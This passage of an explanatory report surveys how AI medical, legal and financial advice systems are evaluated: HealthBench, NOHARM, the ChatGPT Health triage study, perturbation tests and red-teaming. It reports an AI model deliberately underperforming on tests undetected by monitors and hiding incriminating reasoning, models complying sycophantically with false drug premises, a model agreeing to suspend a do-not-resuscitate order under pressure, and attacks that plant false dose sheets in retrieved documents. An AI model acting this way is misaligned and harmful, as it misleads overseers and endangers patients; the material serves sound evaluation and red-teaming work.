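| HealthBench Hard (1,000 difficult conversations) | 31.5 | 33.1 | 36.6 |
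| HealthBench Consensus (34 agreed criteria) | 95.6 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| HealthBench Professional (clinicians' tasks) | 51.8 | 60.5 | 64.7 |

These scores adjust for length, because a longer reply has more chances to meet a criterion. Astra's replies on HealthBench Professional averaged 3,185 characters. OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000, which takes Astra's score from 68.2 to 64.7. On the original HealthBench, Astra's unadjusted score is 56.9, slightly below the 60 that o3 reached in 2025. This is probably because the test no longer measures progress well, rather than because Astra gives worse health advice than o3. OpenAI thinks HealthBench is approaching a "noise ceiling" and recommends HealthBench Professional for new models.

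OpenAI introduced that version in 2026 together with ChatGPT for Clinicians. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports the company's claim that GPT-5.4 beat physicians who had unlimited time and web access. OpenAI both wrote the test and sells the model, so a regulator would want someone else to repeat the comparison.

### Errors that the criteria miss

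Even a perfect grader checks only what the criteria mention. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) took replies from o3, inserted one clinical error in each, and scored both versions. The errors included wrong doses, unsafe drug combinations and advice to wait when the patient needed care. Clinicians reviewed 117 of the pairs, with two clinicians per pair, and in 80% of the reviews the clinician judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

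The original and damaged replies most often got the same score. With ties counted as half a win, the original won about 60% of the time on HealthBench, compared with 50% by chance. HealthBench Professional did barely better than chance, perhaps because it averages about two criteria per question, compared with eleven in HealthBench. So the HealthBench version that best separates new models is worse at detecting a planted error.

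The criteria often caught under-triage and wrong treatments, which physicians had anticipated, but usually missed wrong doses and wrong treatment cut-offs. Nobody can list in advance every number a model might get wrong. Using Gemini 3.1 Pro or GLM 5.2 as the grader still produced mostly ties.

Farrow and colleagues also had software check each claim in a reply against search results. On pairs that the criteria had scored equally, this flagged about 78% of the planted errors. But it flagged something in 55% of the original replies, and nobody established how many of those flags marked real mistakes. The pharmacy could use such a check to decide which replies its pharmacists should read first, but not to replace the pharmacists. The experiment measures only how often the score would reveal these errors, not how often o3 makes them unprompted.

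### NOHARM and the cost of leaving things out

Wu and colleagues built NOHARM around the harm that medical advice could do to a patient. They first released it in December 2025 and have since expanded it. They started with 4,356 questions that doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford Health Care in 2023 and 2024. Three physicians sampled these at random and picked out 149 with enough detail and clinical importance, then changed details that might identify a patient. Specialists reviewed the cases and changed the recommendations slightly or added missing facts in 61% of them. The final set has ten cases from each of ten specialties.

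These cases are closer to practice than exam questions are, but they aren't a random sample of consultations, because the researchers chose equal numbers from each specialty and favored detailed cases. The researchers say their harm rates describe the selected cases and are not clinical event rates.

The researchers listed actions that a doctor might take in each case, rather than writing one correct answer. Eight language models proposed 17,278 actions, and a physician condensed these to 4,249, using additional models to group similar ones. Three physicians then independently rated how appropriate each action was on a scale from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action that scores 7 or more is an error of omission, recommending one that scores 3 or less is an error of commission, and actions in between count as uncertain. Ratings fell within a three-point range for 95.5% of the appropriate and inappropriate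 actions. A harm counted as severe only if all three physicians said so, and otherwise it dropped one level.

The main score weights mild, moderate and severe harms at 1, 8 and 24. The researchers chose these weights because the resulting ranking of the models was stable. That is a good reason for a leaderboard, but it doesn't show that a severe error is 24 times as bad as a mild one. A regulator setting a pass mark would have to choose its own weights and defend them.

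The researchers also validated their grader, a chain of Gemini models, against 1,410 judgments by three physicians. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.804 between the grader and the physicians, and 0.784 among the physicians themselves.

The main results, from 2026, cover 20 language models and four clinical tools that retrieve medical references before answering. The individual models made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and the clinical tools had the lowest error rates. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors, so a test that checked only for false or dangerous statements would have missed most of them. The painkiller adviser could make the same kind of error if it correctly told a customer to stop taking ibuprofen but didn't add that black stools need urgent attention.

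Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of the cases, a higher share than with any of the models. For a patient who can't see a specialist for months, doing nothing may be a fairer comparison than perfect advice.

The omission figures are probably somewhat high for a system that advises doctors. The grader often counted an action as missing when the reply implied it without stating it, and many omissions concerned counselling or follow-up. A doctor can supply the missing advice, but a patient reading the same reply may not be able to.

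The benchmark's 1,100 tasks are also not independent, because 1,000 of them are variants of the same 100 cases. Wu and colleagues report correlations of 0.5 to 0.85 between results from the same case. Adjusted with Kish's design effect, the 1,100 tasks are equivalent to about 120 to 180 independent ones. With 150 independent cases, an observed severe-error rate of 2.9% would be compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 7%.

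To compare the models with people, the researchers gave 101 American generalist physicians six cases each. Physicians with access to GPT-5.4 wrote better plans than those using conventional resources, but scored below many AI systems working alone. They often left out good recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them. A test of the model alone therefore doesn't predict how well a physician using it will do.

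*IatroBench* (2026), another test of clinical omissions, rates their harm from 0 to 4. Across nine harm-reduction scenarios, GPT-5.2 scored between 0.8 and 4, while Claude Opus never scored above 1. In one scenario, GPT-5.2 scored 4 and none of the other five models scored above 2. A regulator that checks only for harmful statements could reward a system for saying too little.

### Legal research and financial planning

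The best-known expert-graded test in law examined tools for lawyers. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) put 202 questions to research products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters in spring 2024 and checked the answers by hand. They registered the questions before running the test, so they couldn't select only those the products answered badly. The set included bar exam questions, disagreements between courts, and 22 questions based on a false premise.

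The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. This definition matters because LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, which in the narrowest sense means only that the linked documents exist. When the researchers asked for notable opinions by the fictional Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, Lexis+ AI cited a real case decided by another judge.

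Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research answered 42%. The three specialist products hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of questions, less often than GPT-4 without a legal database. Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60%. These figures are out of date because LexisNexis released a second generation of its product soon after the test, and the underlying models have changed several times since. The test's definitions are still useful, although they treat misattributing an opinion the same as relying on an overruled constitutional standard. A licensing test for tenants' advice would need to weight those errors by how much they harm the client.

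Finance researchers can also calculate reference answers from an economic model. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) compares simulated advice on saving and investing with the best choices under a life-cycle model and with what survey respondents say they actually do. It also tests whether a fuller prompt, written by the researchers, brings the advice closer to the model. Using an economic model avoids disagreement between experts and lets the tester calculate the best choice for thousands of invented customers. But the calculation is only as good as the model's assumptions, and a customer may have good reasons to depart from it, such as a sick parent or an insecure job. The CFA essays did have a human grader, but they tested exam technique rather than advice to a customer. Neither study had a financial adviser judge whether a particular person received suitable advice, which is what a licensing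 authority would most like to know.

### Test questions in the training data

A model can do well on a test by reproducing memorized answers if the questions were in its training data. Published exams carry this risk. Magesh and colleagues, for instance, took 20 questions word for word from a 2013 bar exam preparation book.

The usual defence is to keep some questions secret. Wu and colleagues published 30% of their cases and withheld the rest. To see what cheating would look like, they gave one model the published cases and answers in its prompt and trained another on them. Both scored almost perfectly on the published cases but not on the secret ones. None of the models they evaluated showed this pattern, and scores on the two sets were closely correlated (0.95).

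Another defence is to write new questions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a computer security test that the company built from flaws discovered in the previous three months, because the model might have seen older ones. A pharmacy could build a similar test from last month's customer questions.

Secret and new questions both detect memorised answers, but neither stops a developer from training a model to score well under a particular kind of marking. Farrow and colleagues cite research in which training on marking criteria raised HealthBench scores, and other research in which it made replies more complete but less factually accurate. A model trained this way could do equally well on secret cases marked with similar criteria. Pharmacists who read some replies without seeing the criteria would be more likely to notice the problem.

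### Graders that make the same mistakes

If the system and the grader both learned an outdated dose, the grader will pass the system's bad advice. The grader's detection rate, *d*, may be acceptable on replies from other models but low for the errors this system makes. HealthBench raises this concern because it uses an OpenAI model to grade other OpenAI models.

Using a grader from another company partly addresses the risk that graders favour their own developer's models. *JHealthBench-L* reports a second ranking, from a different grader, whenever the first grader and the model under test share a developer. Wu and colleagues compared several graders and found that Claude and Gemini also ranked OpenAI's models first, so simple favouritism doesn't explain those models' high scores.

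NOHARM also found evidence that the underlying worry is reasonable. When one model reviewed another's advice, the result was 2.6 percentage points better on average than when a model reviewed its own, which suggests that different models make some different mistakes. They also share some, because developers train them on much of the same text. Eight language models proposed the actions in NOHARM's marking scheme, so an important step that all eight overlooked may be missing from it.

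Only people can check for errors that all the models share, which is another reason for pharmacists to mark some of the replies that the grader passed.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. OpenAI looks for what it calls metagaming, or reasoning about how a reply will be graded or monitored rather than only about the task. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI treats awareness of testing as a limit on what its tests of the model's conduct can establish. It also reports that Astra, when told to evade monitoring, could deliberately underperform in a test without the monitors detecting it.

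That finding comes from setups that pushed the model to evade, and the system card's main examples concern software and security work. When a supplier seeks a licence, the regulator has more reason to worry about the opposite behaviour, a system that takes extra care during the test. A system can also recognise an advice test fairly easily if every case is a neat paragraph that ends with a request for a management plan.

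Developers can read the model's written reasoning for signs that it has detected the test, but this check is becoming less reliable. OpenAI reports that Astra controls its reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Making the test resemble real use is a stronger check. For coding, OpenAI simulated Astra's behaviour on more than 54,000 tasks from its own staff, but treats the result as only one signal about risk.

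Testers could give an advice system the same medical problem as a standard test question and in an ordinary customer chat, then compare the results. A large gap would be a reason to distrust the test score, although wording alone might explain some of the gap. After launch, pharmacists could grade a random sample of real conversations, with customers' consent and without telling the system which ones they will read.

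Some gaps between test results and real use have causes other than recognition. Wu and colleagues tested a set of clinical products by hand, as a user would, and through the automated connection that testers normally use. Whenever they had both results, the product did worse when tested by hand. They ran the two tests on different dates, so product updates may explain the difference.

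## Tests that change the details of a case

In a perturbation test, the tester takes a case with a known answer, changes a detail that should make no difference, and checks whether the advice changes. A simple version gives the system the same problem as a test question and as a customer's chat. If the painkiller adviser tells a customer on warfarin not to take ibuprofen, it should give the same advice when she misspells "ibuprofen", mentions her cat, or adds that her sister takes both drugs without trouble.

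The tester compares the system's advice on the same case before and after changing a detail, and so can attribute different advice to the change rather than to one case being harder than another. A system is brittle if small, irrelevant changes often alter its advice.

### A factorial example

A factorial test uses every combination of the alterations, so two alterations give four versions of each case and four give sixteen. Suppose the pharmacy chain tests typing errors and a friend's reassurance ("my friend says it's nothing") on five cases. The adviser can recommend home treatment, a doctor or the emergency department.

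| Case | Right advice | Plain | Typing errors | Reassurance | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild headache after a bad night | Home | Home | Home | Home | Home |
| Sore ankle, walking normally | Home | Doctor | Doctor | Doctor | Doctor |
| Knee pain, takes warfarin | Doctor | Doctor | Doctor | Home | Home |
| Black stools after ibuprofen | Emergency | Emergency | Emergency | Emergency | Doctor |
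| Swollen face after ibuprofen | Emergency | Emergency | Emergency | Emergency | Emergency |

The adviser gets 13 of the 20 answers right, so its average accuracy is 65%. Its advice on 3 of the 15 altered versions differs from its advice on the plain version, so its flip rate is 20%. It gets every version right in only two of the five cases, or 40%. Testing only the plain versions would have given an accuracy of 80%.

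The ankle case never flips, although the advice is always wrong, so a low flip rate doesn't show that a system is accurate. The reassurance lowers accuracy from 80% to 50%, while typing errors lower it only from 70% to 60%. The customer with black stools gets worse advice only when the message has both the reassurance and typing errors, so a tester who changed one feature at a time would have missed the problem. All three flips are towards less urgent care, and a regulator would want to count these separately from flips towards more urgent care.

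Some flips happen by chance. If a system chooses between two answers and picks the right one 95% of the time, two runs of an identical question will disagree 9.5% of the time. The tester therefore needs to rerun the plain version and subtract the flips that occur anyway. *Accuracy of a Commercial Large Language Model (ChatGPT) to Perform Disaster Triage* tested GPT-4 on 391 simulated patients, running each patient through nine differently worded prompts ten times, and measured the variation between repeats separately from the variation between prompts.

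Random variation also lowers the share of cases that a system gets right in every version, even if the changes have no effect. It lowers HealthBench's worst-of-*k* scores in the same way. Such scores can be compared only between tests with the same number of versions.

### Wording, typing errors and answer options

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered patients' messages in nine ways. They swapped or removed the patient's gender, made the tone uncertain or colourful, and added exclamation marks, typing errors or extra spaces. They also put messages entirely in capitals or lower case. They tested GPT-4, two versions of Llama 3 and a medical model called Palmyra-Med, using messages from 61 cancer cases and 147 Reddit posts.

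After subtracting the flips that occurred when they reran the original messages, the researchers found that the alterations added an average of 7.3 percentage points to the flip rate on whether the patient should manage the problem at home. Typing errors added 7.0 points, extra spaces 6.4 and colourful language 12.9. Cases in which a model wrongly switched to recommending home care rose by about four points. Overall accuracy barely changed, presumably because mistakes in the other direction became rarer, so a regulator who saw only overall accuracy would have missed the increase.

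The result for colourful language is the least secure. A small Llama model wrote those versions, which were 10% to 15% longer than the originals, and a rewrite can accidentally change the medical facts. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), a physician checked 60 machine-written versions of triage cases and found that eight had altered the urgency or content. Gourabathina and colleagues also checked their versions by hand, but some flipped answers may still be sensible responses to a changed case. The results for typing errors and spaces are easier to trust because simple code inserted them. The small Llama model also classified all the answers, which adds some grading error to every result.

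In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) changed the answer options but kept the patient details the same. They took 100 multiple-choice exam questions and replaced each correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 of them. In spring 2025, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on those 68 questions fell from 93% to 84%, o3-mini's from 96% to 79%, and Llama 3.3 70B's from 81% to 43%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o each lost between 26 and 37 percentage points.

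Bedi and colleagues conclude that the models rely on familiar answer patterns, since the medical reasoning hadn't changed. That is plausible, but the new questions may also be harder, because choosing "none of the others" requires ruling out every listed treatment instead of just recognising the correct one. The researchers didn't give the altered questions to doctors, so we don't know how much doctors' scores would have dropped. The experiment is good evidence that exam scores overstate what these models could do, but weaker evidence about advice, because customers rarely supply a list of options.

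Newer models have since replaced the ones tested in both studies, and the two reasoning models in Bedi's study, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost the least accuracy. The percentages shouldn't be applied to a system seeking a licence in 2026, but testers can reuse the methods with little effort, because they can generate typing errors automatically and the right answers stay the same.

### Users who are mistaken

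A customer's opinion is another detail that shouldn't change the advice. Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with its user "sycophancy". *Helpful, harmless, honest?* links it to training on human feedback, because assuming the user is right is an easy way to seem helpful. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* cites work by Sharma and colleagues that found sycophancy in five commercial assistants across four kinds of task.

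*When Helpfulness Backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested five leading models with requests that falsely treated two equivalent drugs as different. Such a request might be to write a notice telling patients to switch from a branded painkiller to its generic form because the brand is dangerous. The models had the knowledge to see that these requests made no sense, but they complied up to 100% of the time.

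The models did better when their instructions allowed them to refuse and reminded them to recall the facts first. Additional training on illogical requests also helped, and the best rejection rates were nearly perfect. A supplier can therefore change this behaviour a good deal without replacing the model, which is another reason to test the whole system with its instructions in place. The 100% figure applies only to the models tested, which date from early 2025 or before.

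In law, the false-premise questions that Magesh and colleagues put to research tools test the same tendency.

A user can also object after the system has given its answer. To test this, the tester responds to the answer with a scripted objection, such as "I don't think that's right, I've always taken them together." The tester should do this after wrong answers as well as right ones, because a system that never changes its answers can't correct its mistakes. Suppose the painkiller adviser gets 80 of 100 cases right. After the objection, it abandons 12 of its right answers and corrects 10 of its wrong ones. Accuracy falls only from 80% to 78%, even though 15% of the customers who first got good advice then got bad advice.

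### The ChatGPT Health triage test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer health tool, on 7 January 2026, and researchers at Mount Sinai in New York tested it from 9 to 11 January. The tool ran on a version of GPT-5 mini at the time. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) published the study in *Nature Medicine* as *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*.

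The researchers wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood tests. They then varied four features of each of the 60 cases. The patient was Black or white, and a man or a woman. Some messages included a misleading comment, such as a friend's view that it was nothing serious, and some mentioned an obstacle to care, such as poor insurance. This gave 16 combinations per case and 960 answers in total. In each answer, ChatGPT Health chose one of four levels of urgency. Three physicians had decided in advance which levels were correct, accepting one level for half of the cases and two neighbouring levels for the other half.

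The supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* breaks down the cases with a single right level.

| Right advice | Answers | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| Doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| Doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

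News headlines reported the 51.6% in the bottom row (33 of 64 answers), which came from only two scenarios. ChatGPT Health under-triaged a worsening asthma attack in 28 of 32 answers, often noting that the patient could still speak in full sentences. It under-triaged diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, in 5 of 32. After the journal's reviewers asked for more evidence, the researchers added stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, and ChatGPT Health directed all 128 of those cases to the emergency department. The under-triage rate across all six emergencies is 17%.

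One reviewer also objected, in the published peer review file, that the 960 runs were not 960 separate tests if the variations rarely changed the system's answer. This is the problem of correlated runs again, and it is severe here, because sixteen versions of one asthma attack mostly test how the system handles that attack and reveal very little about how it handles emergencies in general.

The misleading comments had a clear effect only in the cases with two acceptable levels. In those cases, the recommendation shifted in 32 of 240 answers with a comment and 8 of 240 without one. Only 21 of those 40 shifts were towards less urgent care, since some of the comments were false alarms. Of the 32 shifts with a comment, 30 stayed within the range the physicians had accepted. In the urgent and emergency cases with one right level, under-triage was slightly lower with a comment (13.4%) than without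 (17.9%), a difference that could be due to chance. So the study shows that a friend's opinion can change a close decision, but not that it makes the system miss emergencies.

Race and sex had no significant effect, but the test couldn't have detected a modest one. The under-triage rate was 17.0% for Black patients and 14.3% for white patients, and the true gap could be anywhere from about 8 points lower for Black patients to 14 points higher. In the ketoacidosis case with blood tests, ChatGPT Health under-triaged four of eight Black patients and one of eight white patients, but chance would produce a split at least that uneven more than a quarter of the time. The messages never stated that a patient was white, so the test compared messages that named a race with messages that didn't.

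The most troubling result involved ChatGPT Health's crisis helpline banner. The banner appeared all 16 times for a patient who described suicidal thoughts, but never when the researchers added normal blood results to the same message. It appeared for only 4 of the 14 suicide-related cases, and in one of the other scenarios it appeared more often with test results than without them. The banner is part of the platform, so a test of the model alone would have missed this failure.

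### How the answer format changed the result

An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study's design didn't reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold. The company told Medical Economics that the tool is meant to hold a conversation in which patients answer follow-up questions. The Mount Sinai prompt prevented such questions by instructing the system to choose a level even if it would normally ask for more information. Ramaswamy and colleagues accept that a forced choice excludes hedged advice. They argue that the tool is unlikely to do better with real users, because they give less complete accounts than the study's cases did.

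Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested the objection on six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used the plain version of all 60 Mount Sinai cases and varied whether the message used the original wording or a patient's own style, and whether the model answered with a letter or in prose. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 also converted all the prose answers into levels, including their own.

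| Wording | Answer | Acceptable answers, all 60 cases | Under-triage, four emergency cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Prose | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's style | Prose | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's style | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Overall accuracy hardly depended on the format, but emergency under-triage tripled. In the patient-style prose answers, the graders rated the advice for every under-triaged emergency at the 24–48 hour level. For ketoacidosis without blood tests, the models typically told the patient to check glucose and ketones at once, get seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high. No level on the scale matches that advice. The graders had to score the main recommendation and ignore the conditions, so they often chose the lower level. When the same models had to answer the same message by choosing a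 letter, they all chose the emergency department.

The effect can also run the other way. In an earlier experiment with a different asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of its 25 letter answers but in all 25 of its prose answers. An earlier version of the paper had concluded that natural conversation corrects triage errors, but the researchers withdrew that claim after the larger test.

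The replication makes it hard to treat 52% as a general property of AI triage, but it doesn't show that the figure is wrong for ChatGPT Health. The researchers couldn't access the product in Australia, and the models gave new answers in each format, so the difference may come partly from the advice itself and not only from how it was scored. All six models also under-triaged the asthma case without test results, in eight of 12 letter answers and in every patient-style prose answer. That counts as a failure by the standard of the three doctors at Mount Sinai, who called the case an emergency based on asthma guidelines, but the physician who audited the replication disagreed with them.

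The replication therefore reproduced both the accuracy of about 80% on the plain cases and the asthma problem on 2026 models. It couldn't reproduce the ketoacidosis failures, because ChatGPT Health had handled the plain versions correctly and failed only on some altered ones. It also didn't test the crisis banner or the effects of a friend's comment, race or sex.

Other tests of 2026 models found under-triage in different cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports under-triage in 8% of ChatGPT-5.5's answers to high-risk breathing questions, 16% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's and 22% of Grok 4.1's. With 50 answers per model, ChatGPT-5.5's true rate could be between about 2% and 19%. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found 23 under-triaged emergencies, and the chatbots rated their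 confidence as high in all of them, so asking them how sure they were would not have caught the errors.

### When the advice ought to change

A system that told every customer to see a doctor would have a flip rate of zero. To catch such a system, testers also need the reverse test, where they change a decisive fact and check that the advice changes too. The chain could write pairs of cases in which two customers have the same knee pain but only one takes warfarin, and give credit only when the adviser gets both right. For a tenant facing eviction, the decisive fact might be whether the deadline to respond has passed. A test of financial advice could change whether a pension saver has other emergency savings.

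The ChatGPT Health test included a similar comparison. Blood results that confirm ketoacidosis should make emergency advice more likely, but ChatGPT Health sent all 16 patients to the emergency department without them and only 11 with them. It recognised the condition in its explanations, then described normal potassium and kidney results as reassuring. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) reports that in sequential triage, where facts arrive in stages, models stick to the patient's first complaint and fail to take account of later facts.

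Tests that remove a fact are harder to interpret, because the right answer may change too. ChatGPT Health told all 16 patients with a sore throat to stay at home when a negative strep test was included. Without the test result, it told 13 of the 16 to see a doctor. The study counts those 13 as errors because it used the same right answer for both versions, but a cautious doctor might also want to rule out strep. Fraile Navarro and colleagues similarly criticize the ketoacidosis case for leaving out a glucose reading, which someone with known diabetes would usually have.

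When a fact is missing, the best response is often to ask for it. In the replication, 37% of the patient-style prose answers asked the patient something, and 60% made the advice to seek more urgent care depend on information the model didn't have. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose writing the patient's answers in advance, so that the system can ask questions before the tester scores its advice. The chain could do this for warfarin by scripting the reply "yes, every day" and giving it only if the adviser asks about other medicines.

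### Why a flip rate is not a failure rate

One repeatable flip is enough to show that a system's advice depends on something it shouldn't. It doesn't show how many customers will be affected, because the tester chose the alterations and how often each appears. In a factorial test, half of all patients mention a friend's reassurance. In the worked example, accuracy was 80% without reassurance and 50% with it, which averages to 65%. If only one customer in ten mentions a reassuring friend, the expected accuracy is 77%, but this assumes that typing errors and the five cases are as common in real use as in the test, which is almost certainly false.

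The choice of cases also affects the result. Adding four textbook emergencies to the Mount Sinai test cut the under-triage rate from 52% to 17%, although the system hadn't changed. Different cases could have raised it. Neither percentage can be used to estimate how many people with emergencies ChatGPT Health under-triages, because nobody sampled the people who bring emergencies to it.

Many flips are also harmless, such as when a friend's comment moves the advice between two acceptable levels. A test that finds no flips still covers only the alterations someone thought of, so it gives little protection against an attacker who invents new ones.

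A regulator can still use these results to set conditions. If reassurance from a friend makes the painkiller adviser less cautious about black stools, the supplier can add a rule that sends every customer who reports black stools to urgent care. The tester would then check the rule with new wordings, and with customers whose stools are dark for a harmless reason, such as taking iron tablets.

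## Adversarial red-teaming

A red-teamer uses each answer to choose what to try next, whereas a tester who alters cases usually decides on the changes before seeing any answers. Red-teamers can therefore find failures that nobody listed in advance. Because they look for weak spots, their cases aren't a random sample, so the earlier statistical limits on failure rates don't apply. The exercise produces a list of faults, with notes on who could trigger each one and what harm would follow.

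### Threats to an advice system

The organisers start by writing the threat model. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reviewed six public exercises on models such as GPT-4 and Claude. Broad aims, such as looking for "harmful" behaviour, were more common than specific ones. Organisers hoped that a broad aim would produce varied attacks, but some testers with little time kept returning to whichever subject made the model fail most easily.

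The threat model for the pharmacy's painkiller adviser should therefore be specific. It might start with a customer who wants codeine and will invent any symptoms or credentials needed to get it recommended.

Other users want approval rather than a drug. *The PIEE Cycle*, which sets out a red-teaming procedure for clinical models, gives the example of a surgeon who asks a model to endorse nose surgery on a patient with badly controlled diabetes. The model's response advised caution but left the final decision to the surgeon. A tenant could seek the same endorsement for withholding rent, and a saver for putting a whole pension into one company's shares. These users may mean no harm, but they have made up their minds and want an expert-sounding answer that agrees with them.

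An attacker can also tamper with the documents that the system retrieves, rather than manipulate the conversation. If someone adds a sheet with the wrong maximum dose to the pharmacy's drug information, every customer who asks about that drug may get the wrong dose, even if they ask honestly and carefully, whereas a customer who lies about his symptoms mostly endangers himself. Similarly, a legal adviser might retrieve a forged judgment, or an investment adviser might retrieve a research note that a promoter invented. The organisers need to test whether an outsider can get a document into the collection, and whether the system follows a false document already there. The risk is probably greatest for a system that searches the open web, since anyone can publish a page.

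Some of the worst failures happen without an attacker. A customer might mention, halfway through a long conversation about headaches, that she doesn't care whether she wakes up tomorrow. A system that has been agreeable for 20 messages may carry on discussing tablets. *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (Chang, Farah and colleagues, 2025) reports a related case. A tester played a relative of an 89-year-old cancer patient who had asked not to be resuscitated, and GPT-3.5 played the oncologist. After the relative pleaded and threatened to sue, as a real relative might without trying to break the system, the model said it would suspend the order for the night.

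### Access, team and rules

The organisers then decide what the testers may see and change. Ordinary customer access shows what an outsider could do. More access speeds up the search for failures and helps testers work out which part failed, but a successful attack then doesn't prove that a customer could do the same. Feffer and colleagues found that expert teams sometimes get a model without its safety filters.

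The pharmacy could give its testers ordinary accounts for the codeine threat and, for the false dose sheet, a copy of the system whose documents they can edit. In both cases the testers should attack the complete system, as Microsoft's red team does. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes how that team imitates real attacks on systems from end to end.

Chang and colleagues assembled 80 people, including clinicians, engineers and students, and put at least one medical and one computing expert at every table. They observed that the clinicians brought medically relevant and ethically difficult scenarios, while the technical participants knew how to phrase requests to test the models' limits. This is an impression from one event, but it is plausible, because an engineer may not know which drug combinations are dangerous and a doctor may stop trying after the model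 first refuses.

The red team's rules determine which faults it can find. Chang and colleagues asked for realistic prompts and ruled out hostile commands that nobody would use in medical care. This kept the exercise close to ordinary work but did not test what a determined attacker could do. The pharmacy needs results for both ordinary use and deliberate attacks, and should report them separately. Its rules should also keep testers away from real customers' records and limit their time or number of attempts.

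### What different testers find

Clinicians are good at recognising advice that reads well but would hurt someone, while lawyers can find answers that are correct but illegal to give. *Legal red teaming, one year in* (2025), by the law firm DLA Piper, describes testing whether clients' chatbots, including some for patients and physicians, comply with consumer, privacy and medical-practice law. A slight change in phrasing can turn a general statement into medical advice, and the firm warns that technical testing may miss this. For a licensing authority, that is a fault even if the advice is good, because the product may have gone beyond its scope of practice. The paper is better evidence of what lawyers look for than of how often chatbots fail, because DLA Piper sells this service and publishes no failure rates.

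Security specialists, such as those at Mindgard who tested the system in Utah's prescription-renewal pilot, concentrate on getting past a system's protections. They are the obvious people to check whether an outsider could alter the pharmacy's dose sheet.

Software can try far more inputs than any of these people. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared an automated search with manual testing by experts on an open model, GPT-OSS-20B, allowing each method the same number of queries. The software found 47 faults and the experts found 12. The test covered general threats, such as leaking data and misusing tools, rather than bad advice. Allowing an equal number of queries also favors software, which sends them quickly, while an expert may spend an hour thinking about one.

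DLA Piper, by contrast, reports that its lawyers found legal risks more effectively than its automated attempts did, though the lawyers couldn't cover as many variations. Both findings can be true if software is better at producing attempts and experts are better at recognising bad answers. The pharmacy could have software generate thousands of conversations and have pharmacists read those that a grader flags, plus a sample of the rest.

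### Severity and records

The organisers should agree on a severity scale before testing begins, because afterwards the supplier has a reason to argue that every finding is minor. The pharmacy might use this scale.

| Severity | Possible harm | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Inconvenience or small expense | Recommends a dearer brand without reason | Repair in the next update |
| Moderate | Temporary illness | Suggests a drug that irritates the customer's stomach | Repair or restrict before launch |
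| Severe | Hospital treatment or lasting injury | Suggests ibuprofen to a customer on warfarin | Repair and retest before launch |
| Critical | Death, or serious harm to many people | Gives every customer a dangerous dose from a false document | No launch until an independent team has retested |

The scale measures only harm, so the report should also state how many people a fault could affect and how much skill it takes to trigger. A moderate fault that any customer can cause may deserve attention before a severe one that takes an expert three weeks to trigger.

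Averages across kinds of failure hide these differences. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) tests agents, which are systems that act through tools. In one set of its medical results, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 failed 16.6% of the time overall, and one running GPT-5.4 failed 37.5% of the time. But the Claude agent ignored a patient's allergy in 60% of the relevant cases, compared with 10% for the GPT agent. The GPT agent did worse mainly on costly tests, costly drugs and diagnosis. A pharmacy would care more about the allergy failures. The two agents also ran on different supporting software, so the models may not account for the whole difference.

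For each attempt, the testers should save the full conversation, the retrieved documents, any action by the filters, and the version of every system component. They also need to log unsuccessful attempts to calculate how often an attack works. When an attack succeeds, they repeat it several times.

### Repair, retest and disclosure

A supplier can respond to a finding by changing the system's instructions, filters, documents or training, or by removing a feature. In *SafeMed-R1*, Ding, Bian and colleagues (2026) describe how they trained a Chinese medical model on safety and ethics cases and red-teamed it. They report that, in their own test, it produced about 3–5% fewer unsafe outputs under attack than the model they started from, which is a modest gain.

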